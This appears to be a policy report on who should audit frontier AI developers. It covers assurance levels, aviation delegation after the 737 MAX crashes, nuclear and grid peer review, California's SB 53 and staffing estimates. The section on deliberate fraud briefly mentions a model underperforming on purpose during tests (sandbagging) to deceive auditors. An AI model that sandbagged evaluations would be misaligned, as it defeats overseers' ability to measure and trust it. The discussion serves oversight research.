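| AAL-4, very high | Continuously: tamper-evident records, hardware tests, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or break well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

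An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat the company's tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for situations like arms-control treaties, in which each side expects the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

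The costs are rough estimates, and computing alone can use up much of the budget. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that one METR investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers charge for use of their models. OpenAI paid for the credits, and without such support a small non-profit could not afford many investigations of that size. But even a million dollars is small beside the cost of training a frontier model, so a shortage of skilled auditors is likely to limit audits more than their price.

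### Why the two highest levels are not yet feasible

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor has to know that the company has left out nothing important. This is difficult because small actions can have large consequences. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out on a portable drive. The auditor might offer rewards to whistleblowers, or compare the company's hardware with a verifiable record of what it trained, though the technology for such records is still immature.

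A second problem is secrecy, because the information that would convince an outsider is often what the company most needs to protect. One answer is to vet auditors strictly and divide the secrets among them. Another is to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. These proofs still need too much computation for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the auditor's test questions, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

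Even complete information soon goes out of date, so the auditor also needs continuous monitoring. A company could admit resident auditors, as nuclear plants and the largest banks already do. It could also install a device that sends the auditor a small, agreed stream of data about a data centre but cannot carry commands back in. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to pilot both methods now. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, which could push the target dates back.

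### An auditor of auditors

Higher assurance levels would be worth little if a lax firm could award them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, with final approval from the government, and would accredit auditors and inspect their work. It could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. As a non-profit, it could pay higher salaries than a government department. To test an audit, it might give a second auditor the same access and see whether the conclusions match.

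Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it. Many seats would go to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Until such a body exists, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality. This is at best a stopgap, because AI companies would help fund the scrutiny of their own auditors.

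Some auditors also want such oversight. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm asks who audits the AI auditors under a recent White House agreement. Her firm already sells accredited AI assessments, so strict accreditation rules could help it compete with newer rivals.

### From licensed private regulators to verification organisations

An older proposal would give private firms a larger role than auditing. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments license private regulators. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and each regulator would devise its own rules and technology for achieving it. Companies would have to buy the services of one regulator but could choose which.

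Such competition could reward the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark argue that the regulators would compete on price and method but not on safety, because the government would hold them all to the same outcome and could withdraw their licences. This works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can count car accidents every month, but a catastrophe caused by AI may be so rare that a bad regulator looks as good as a careful one until one happens. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a longer version of the argument, Hadfield and Clark accept that such markets will not work in all circumstances.

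Later versions made the scheme voluntary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, and that developers could choose to be certified by one of them. Certified developers would gain protection from some legal claims (a "safe harbour"), which the private body could revoke if they broke its rules. The commission would regularly audit the private bodies and decide whether to renew their licences.

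Today's "independent verification organisations" follow the same pattern. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety outcomes, licensed experts check whether AI systems meet them, and companies take part voluntarily in return for a mark of trust and more legal certainty. Fathom has spent two years developing the model, and Hadfield gave the main speech at its February 2026 workshop. California has since passed a law on designating such organisations (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Fathom also reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot and that members of Congress from both parties have introduced a federal bill.

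Legal protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits, but it also makes a weak audit more harmful. If a developer could escape lawsuits by passing an easy check, victims would lose a remedy and the public would gain little safety. Brundage and colleagues say broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

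### The poor record on deliberate fraud

Private auditors often fail to notice when a client deliberately deceives them. Wirecard, a German payments company, received clean audits for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, meaning high confidence but no guarantee, while much of the public assumes that a clean audit rules out fraud. An AI developer could deceive its auditor by hiding a failed test or an entire model. The model might also perform badly on purpose during a test, which evaluators call sandbagging.

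Brundage and colleagues concede the poor record but reply that an audit regime must either state plainly that it does not cover deception, or require much deeper access and harder tests and punish companies that mislead auditors. Their assurance levels make that choice visible. AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to expose a determined liar. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 is designed to detect even sophisticated deception. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and say so in the report.

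This answer is candid, but the levels that deal with fraud do not yet work. For now, a private audit of a frontier developer depends on the company's good faith, so it offers little reassurance to a reader who distrusts the company. A company can deceive state inspectors too, but inspectors can usually demand documents under threat of punishment. Legislators could give private auditors some of that protection without waiting for new technology. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already makes it unlawful for the officers and directors of a listed company to mislead its auditor, and a law on AI audits could do the same for frontier developers.

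## The case for supervised self-checking: aviation and electricity

Outside auditors depend on what a company shows them, whereas the company's own engineers have known the product since the earliest designs. Supporters of self-checking would therefore let company staff do most of the checking, while a regulator writes the rules, authorises the checkers and reviews a sample of their work. Under delegated checking, the staff make official findings on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator can withdraw that power.

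The amount of work is another reason to have the company do the checking. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, told lawmakers that his agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do the work that manufacturers' designated staff do for it, according to the Associated Press' *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019). Elwell was defending the FAA after two crashes and had reason to make the alternative look expensive, but even 2,500 more employees would be a very large expansion.

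In some industries, companies also have a reason to police each other. A serious accident at one nuclear plant can turn voters and regulators against every plant, so each operator has to worry about the worst-run one. Engineers from another company know the equipment and can recognise excuses that an official might accept.

### How the FAA delegates its checks

The FAA has delegated checks for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote this report after an 18-month investigation. A new airliner goes through roughly these steps:

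1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design, and the two sides settle which safety rules apply. For a new version of an old model, the company can ask for an amended certificate, and many unchanged parts then have to meet only the older rules.
2. The company writes plans for proving that each part of the design meets the rules, whether by calculation, ground test or flight test. The FAA decides which items to keep for itself and which to delegate.
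3. Company engineers run the tests and write up the results. An FAA engineer judges the items the agency has kept. For the rest, an "authorised representative", a company employee who acts for the FAA, decides whether the design complies and signs for it.
4. The FAA reviews some of the delegated work, its pilots fly the aircraft, and the agency issues the type certificate.
5. The FAA approves the factory's production system. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which either an FAA inspector or an authorised company employee can issue.

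The FAA can delegate a finding but remains responsible for it. It is supposed to delegate findings about designs that are well understood or low-risk, and to stay directly involved in anything new or safety-critical.

In 2005 the FAA adopted its present system, Organization Designation Authorization. The agency had previously appointed individual engineers as its representatives, but it now authorises a whole company to run a unit of them, and has a much smaller part in approving the unit's members. The company pays and supervises these representatives, so they work for both the FAA and a business the FAA regulates.

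### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. A single sensor could trigger MCAS, and if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

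Boeing's safety assessment described a weaker version of MCAS than the one the company sold. After test flights, Boeing increased the amount MCAS could move the tail at a time from up to 0.6 degrees to up to 2.5, but it did not send the FAA a revised assessment. Boeing also assumed pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

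An international team of aviation authorities found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated them to Boeing. Gates (2019), in *How FAA delegated a pivotal 737 safety analysis to Boeing*, reported that FAA managers had pushed their engineers to delegate safety assessments and approve the results quickly. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 employees for about 1,500 authorised representatives, and only six of its 24 engineers were senior. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so the process itself could let such a flaw through.

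The representatives were also under pressure. In an internal Boeing survey of November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". The survey does not show how many gave in. The House committee found several cases in which representatives knew of a safety problem and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had raised the problem inside Boeing. In these cases the FAA did not benefit from Boeing's closer knowledge of its product, which is the main argument for delegation, because that knowledge stayed inside the company.

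In February 2017, a month before the certification, three unions that represent FAA staff had warned the agency that it contradicted human nature to assume a profit-making company would always make the right findings under heavy financial pressure. They also thought that later spot checks would probably miss an unsafe design.

The House committee believes that FAA specialists would probably have seen the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. That is plausible but hard to prove. The FAA had itself reviewed Boeing's safety assessment of the lithium batteries in the 787, an earlier airliner, and had not noticed that the assessment left out the worst effects of a battery fire. Two of these batteries caught fire in January 2013. The committee also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts, for instance over the 787's protection against lightning.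 Keeping more of the work inside the FAA would not have solved that problem.

Others defended the system. According to The New York Times' *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* (2019), FAA staff spent 110,000 hours on the certification and flew or supported 297 test flights. After the crashes, the transportation secretary appointed a panel of aviation and safety experts, which wrote the Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The panel recommended changes but opposed dismantling the system or its use of delegation, as FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reported.

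### Where the "96%" figure comes from

Critics often say that Boeing certified 96% of its own work. That figure is for 2018 and comes from an unnamed FAA official cited in the same New York Times investigation, which the Bend Bulletin reprinted as *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis*.

The official reports give other figures. The House committee cites a June 2020 timeline by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), according to which four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. That figure includes companies other than Boeing and is for the year after the FAA certified the first MAX. For the MAX itself, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The 96% figure may be right for Boeing in 2018, but neither report confirms it, and it does not describe the certification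 of the MAX.

These percentages don't measure risk, because they count a test of the cabin lights the same as an assessment of the flight controls. A regulator could safely delegate 95% of the tasks if it kept the 5% most critical to safety. The FAA delegated one of those critical tasks when it certified the MAX.

### What the FAA took from Boeing and gave back

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the company's choice of representatives, and manufacturers must tell the agency about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical system, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Managers who interfere with a representative's work expose the company to fines. The inspector general had made 14 recommendations, and its website lists two as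 still open, including one on the rule that lets new technology into old designs.

The FAA has since kept more of the difficult work. When it approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The review took almost a decade, and the FAA also required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system.

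The next failure was in the factory. On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Four bolts were missing, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, as well as ineffective FAA inspections and audits.

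This accident is a problem for critics of delegation as well as for Boeing. The FAA had withdrawn Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so FAA inspectors were certifying every new MAX when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory. An inspector at the end of the production line cannot easily see that bolts are missing behind a finished cabin wall.

The FAA then found hundreds of violations at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. A Boeing employee had also pressed an authorised representative to approve a MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the representative had correctly determined that the aircraft did not comply. The FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for all of this, the most the law allowed. Pressure on representatives had therefore continued after the 2020 reform.

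The FAA has since returned most of the certification authority it took from Boeing, according to *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) and the agency's announcements.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | FAA takes over airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
| 2022 | FAA takes over those for the 787, because of production faults |
| January 2024 | After the panel failure, FAA grounds the MAX 9 for two weeks and then limits MAX production to 38 a month |
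| May 2025 | FAA renews Boeing's delegation for three years |
| September 2025 | Boeing and FAA begin to issue certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks |
| Late 2025 to May 2026 | FAA raises the production limit to 42 a month, then supports 47 |
| July 2026 | Boeing again issues the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |

The FAA (2025) presented the alternate weeks as a limited return of delegation, and they also served as a rough experiment. The FAA (2026) reported that over eight months, production quality was comparable whether Boeing or FAA inspectors issued the certificates. It concluded that its inspectors could do more good earlier in the manufacturing process. But Boeing knew about the comparison and had a strong reason to be careful in its own weeks, so the result may not last once the comparison ends.

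The FAA has kept some direct checks. It approved the MAX 10, the longest version of the 737 MAX, in October 2026 after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that, as of late November, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from its new 737 assembly line.

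### The safety record

Supporters of delegation can point to one of the best safety records of any industry. American airlines ran more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had one passenger death in the whole period. Deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years, according to FAA figures in a report by the Senate Commerce Committee. Manufacturers were doing more of their own certification for much of this time, so extensive delegation is at least compatible with very safe flying.

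The safety record is weaker evidence about certification than it seems, because airline safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, whose effects are hard to separate. The figures for American airlines also leave out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft.

The House committee thinks this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent. When accidents are so rare, a regulator can weaken its checks for years before a crash reveals the mistake, so it has to watch for smaller signs of trouble. Boeing had shown some by 2015, when the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against it, many over known problems that the company had failed to correct. The FAA settled them all for $12 million and the threat of $24 million more. Boeing had earned more than $80 billion in gross profit over the years when most of the violations occurred.

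### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear operators review one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and experienced people from other operators. The team watches the crews at work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, and grades the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it tells the assembled chief executives how each plant did. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance premiums.

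The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the scheme in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the main condition for its success, that an accident at one plant could ruin every operator. Rees also shows how much INPO relied on the federal regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's leaders a damning letter about its management, and the top executives soon left. Persuasion by other operators worked much better once everyone had seen that the regulator could shut a plant down.

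Other conditions helped. Most operators sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so they lost no customers by sharing their mistakes and could usually recover the cost of improvements. They ran similar reactors. Many of their managers had served in the nuclear navy and agreed on what a well-run plant looked like.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, so INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement. INPO's reviews can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed the damage while it was developing.

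### Security audits of the power grid

The companies that run the power grid began with voluntary standards too. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made grid standards legally binding. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, now manages them under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

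Industry experts draft the standards and the industry votes on them. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a problem, but it does not write the text. The security standards cover, for example, who can enter a control centre, who can log in to its computers, and how the company must respond to an intrusion.

Six regional bodies audit the companies for NERC, visiting those with the most important control functions at least once every three years. Between audits, companies certify their own compliance and report their own violations. Most known violations are disclosed this way. Companies have good reason to report a violation, because an auditor may find it later and the penalty will then be heavier. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. In 2019 NERC sought a $10 million penalty for 127 security violations by a company that the press identified as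 Duke Energy.

This scheme depends less on goodwill than INPO's, because the standards are legally binding and FERC can review penalties and run its own audits. But the companies help write the rules they must follow, so a costly measure may take years to win enough votes. An auditor who checks written requirements can also pass a company whose systems a skilled attacker could still break into.

### California trusts developers to write their own rules

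The closest equivalent for frontier AI is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

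SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that because the companies hold much of the expertise, SB 53 relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. They defend this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers settle on stricter rules, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. They also think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, and that the government must receive enough information about serious incidents.

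So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The FAA writes the safety standard and lets Boeing's staff decide whether an aircraft meets it, whereas SB 53 lets the developer write the standard too. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law sets no minimum safety measures and is hard to update. A developer can replace its framework with a weaker one if it publishes the new version and explains the change. No one inside the company has the legal duties of an FAA representative, who must refuse to sign if the product does not comply.

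### Internal audit at AI companies

A developer could appoint someone to check whether it follows its framework. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a unit that reports to the board, as internal auditors in banks and listed companies do. Its head would draw up an audit plan based on the company's main risks for the board to approve. They found little evidence that anyone currently audits how AI developers run themselves, since most outside assessment covers particular model capabilities or standard security certificates.

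The unit could examine much the same areas as an outside auditor would: the models, the security and monitoring around them, and the company's governance, including who can stop a release and whether warnings reach the board.

Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly because developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. Audits of security and governance are cheaper and stay valid longer. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose auditing each area on its own schedule instead of once a year.

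They favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive material could stay with a few employees, while outsiders see less or work in a secure room. This arrangement reduces the risk of leaks but makes the unit less independent than an outside firm. The proposal would also help companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks them to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate.

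Gomez and colleagues describe how such a unit could work, but they have no results from an AI company to show that it would work. Boeing's experience suggests two difficulties. Internal auditors, like Boeing's representatives, would depend on the company for their salaries and careers. Reporting to the board also helps only if the directors want to hear bad news, and Boeing's board had no committee devoted to aircraft safety until after the second crash. A law could require the auditors to report serious unresolved dangers to a regulator, which would address the silence that the House committee found among Boeing's representatives.

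Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. But internal audit can support outside audit without replacing it. An outside auditor with only a few weeks at a developer could learn a great deal from the files of a good internal audit unit.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and their engineers could understand one another's work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a small peer review, testing each other's models and publishing what they found. The companies also share some risk, because a catastrophe at one could bring severe restrictions on all.

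AI developers compete much more directly than the nuclear operators did. A utility gained nothing when a plant in another state closed, but an AI developer could win customers from a rival that had to withdraw a model. It also has trade secrets to protect and could lose its lead by delaying for safety. These pressures put AI developers closer to Boeing, which developed the MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, than to INPO.

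AI developers also lack a regulator like the NRC or the FAA. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the FAA could ground the MAX, limit its production and take back Boeing's right to certify it. Without such powers, a regulator has few ways to restrict a company whose own checks it no longer trusts.

The FAA delegates checks on what engineers already understand and is supposed to keep checks on anything new for itself. Under the same rule, an AI developer's staff could reasonably check routine matters, such as who has access to model weights. But nobody yet understands the dangerous abilities of each new model well, so the regulator would have to run those tests itself.

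## The case for matching the auditor to the risk: a study of nine industries

The FAA delegates familiar checks and keeps new ones for itself. Supporters of the fourth view would apply this idea more widely, choosing between officials, private firms and company staff according to what needs auditing. Some regimes already mix these auditors within a single industry. The US Defense Department, for example, reserves its own assessors for the contractors with the most sensitive information. Stein and colleagues looked for the same pattern across nine industries and used their findings to propose how to divide up the auditing of AI.

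### Nine industries and seven factors

The study covers critical infrastructure sectors in which companies file many patents, a sign of rapid change like that in AI. It examines a typical product or security system in each. Eight of the cases are American: aircraft, medical devices, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, the power grid and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. For each case, the study records who develops the audit, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who checks the auditors.

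They then described each industry by seven factors. They could not get direct data on some of these, such as the average cost of an audit, so they used a proxy for each and scored the results as low (1), medium (2) or high (3).

| Factor | Proxy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood of a related accident in the British government's risk register | Failure of the national electricity grid, "catastrophic": high |
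| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the international (ISO) standards, and the share still in development | Aircraft, about 3,450 pages, 8% in development: medium |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | Aircraft, trials in real use and site visits: high |
| Sensitivity of the information | The strictest official rules on who may see it | Nuclear cybersecurity, security checks required: high |
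| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | Airlines, 1,030: high |
| Rarity of the skills | Typical salary | Credit rating analyst, $105,000: low |
| Public concern | Google News results, 2019–2024 | Power grid cybersecurity, 50,000: low |

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000. For AI, Stein and colleagues assumed six developers, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. That gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, well above the 1,000 that counts as high.

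The first four factors in the table make up what the study calls criticality. It argues that a critical audit needs an independent, competent auditor with good access, even if that auditor is slow and expensive. In a large market with many companies, speed and cost matter more because there are thousands of audits to carry out.

### The association with public involvement

The table below shows the scores from the study's appendix. Criticality is the average of the four scores. The last column is Stein and colleagues' ranking of how heavily public bodies are involved, where 1 means the most.

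| Industry | Harm | Uncertainty | Verification | Sensitivity | Criticality | Public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Aviation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Medical devices | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Online platforms | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Contractor cybersecurity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 | 5 |
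| Radio devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 | 7 |
| Company accounts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Credit ratings | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 9 |

In the four industries at the top of the involvement ranking, the regulator helps with all three steps of the audit. For defence contractors it takes part in two, and in the remaining four industries it only helps develop the standards. Stein and colleagues ranked the industries within these groups by the role of private parties.

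The two columns on the right largely match. Their rank correlation is about 0.91, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean unrelated ones. The power grid fits worst, because the industry's own organisation does most of the auditing even though a successful attack on the grid could be catastrophic and the information is highly sensitive.

### The three-step logic

Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a procedure for policymakers. The first step is to ask whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body should do the audit or appoint the auditor. A company may safely choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the tests follow a standard procedure.

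The next question is who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. Private auditors become more attractive when there are many audits to do and none of them exposes sensitive information. The answers to both questions show which qualities matter most, and the last step is to pick the kind of auditor who has them.

An AI developer needs several different audits, and the procedure leads to a different result for each. The table shows what Stein and colleagues think these audits require. The staff numbers are for one new model, one to three years after the study, if the risks prove to be high. They come from a survey of eleven people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits.

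| Audit | Skills | How the auditor gets the evidence | Staff for the main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Compliance | Documents and interviews | 1–3 for 2–8 weeks |
| Security | Cybersecurity | Inspections and simulated attacks | 2–5 for a month |
| Standard benchmarks | Machine learning | Automated black-box tests | 1–3 for a week |
| Adversarial tests | Machine learning and a field such as biology | Long manual tests, often with grey-box or white-box access | 10–100 for a month |
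| Effects on users and society | Social science | User studies, pilots and usage data | 10–100 for a month |

They would therefore give adversarial tests for national security risks to officials and government-appointed experts, and leave governance, most security audits and benchmarks to private firms under public oversight. Studies of AI's effects on society are harder to assign. They reveal few dangerous secrets, but there is no standard method for them, so the first step implies that a developer should not yet choose who carries them out.

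The division depends on how dangerous AI is, and Stein and colleagues gave only a range for AI on each of the four criticality factors. At the bottom of every range AI scores 1.5, the same as company accounts, and at the top it scores 3.0, more than any of the nine industries. Somebody who thinks frontier models are about as risky as misleading accounts could follow all three steps and choose private auditors for everything. The procedure can help people agree on an auditor only if they already agree about the risk.

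Stein and colleagues' framework also leaves room for disagreement about efficiency. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI is complex and its details sensitive, but they still want private firms to do most of the auditing, partly because they doubt that governments can keep enough experts. Stein and colleagues are more hopeful that governments can do so where the public cares about the risk. Brundage and colleagues' other reason is that private auditing spreads power. None of the framework's seven factors covers this, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their framework deals poorly with the distribution of power.

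Some of the same researchers later set out four approaches to developing the tests, one of them led by government, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025). They see a conflict of interest when companies assess their own models, but also note that a good test requires information and skill. They add that developing a test can be hard to separate from running it, which makes it less practical to divide the steps neatly.

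### How many officials would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimate staffing for AI audits by scaling each regulator's auditing staff to the American AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion. For aviation, they counted 1,822 FAA staff and $63 billion of revenue. That is 28.9 people per billion dollars, which would mean about 720 people for AI.

AI revenue has grown greatly since then. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic $16.96 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Together they took in more in three months than the study's figure for the whole American industry in a year. At that rate they would take in about $108 billion a year, and the same method would give these numbers.

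| Regulator used as the model | Staff per $1 billion | AI staff at $25 billion | AI staff at $108 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 6.5 | 160 | 710 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 13.6 | 340 | 1,460 |
| Aviation | 28.9 | 720 | 3,120 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 100 | 2,500 | 10,800 |

The nuclear figures here differ from the published ones because the paper appears to contain an error. Stein and colleagues give 66.7 staff per billion dollars of revenue, but 36 staff divided by $0.36 billion is 100 per billion.

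The new totals are rough. Dina notes that Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. The $108 billion also includes sales outside the United States and leaves out other developers, such as Google.

Better accounts would not fix the method, because revenue is a poor guide to how much auditing a company needs. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but the company did not have 13 times as many models to audit. Its revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, so at the aviation ratio the government would have needed about 1,330 auditors for Anthropic alone in the summer and 1,960 by the autumn.

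Prices distort the result too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. A developer that halves its prices and sells the same amount loses half its revenue, but its models remain just as dangerous.

The aviation ratio itself is also shaky. The $63 billion is revenue from commercial aircraft, but about 1,370 of the 1,822 staff belong to the FAA's Flight Standards Service, which mainly oversees airlines, pilots and repair shops. Excluding those staff leaves 452 and lowers the staffing estimate for a $25 billion AI industry from 720 to about 180. Both the 1,370 and the 452 are estimates, because Stein and colleagues assumed that each unit splits its staff evenly among its duties.

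Stein and colleagues call their figures a simplistic first estimate and say that the size of the AI industry need not match the demand for audits. Their survey offers a better starting point because it measures the work itself, so the estimate would not double just because the industry doubled in size. The tasks in the survey add up to between 55 and 460 months of one person's time per model. Six developers that each released a major model every 110 days would produce about 20 models a year, and auditing them would take 90 to 760 full-time staff. Adding up all the lowest and all the highest answers exaggerates the range, and private auditors and the companies themselves would do part of this work. Still, the estimate supports the study's conclusion that a large country may need hundreds of public auditors.

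More than 70% of that time goes into four open-ended tasks: tests by outside experts, attempts to draw out hidden abilities, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. A regulator could therefore save much more time by standardising these tasks than by cutting its governance audits.

### How far to trust the scores

The study covers only nine industries, and Stein and colleagues describe their method as exploratory. They set many of the boundaries between low, medium and high based on how the nine cases were distributed, and they admit that the categories are somewhat arbitrary. Other researchers could reasonably have chosen different industries or drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

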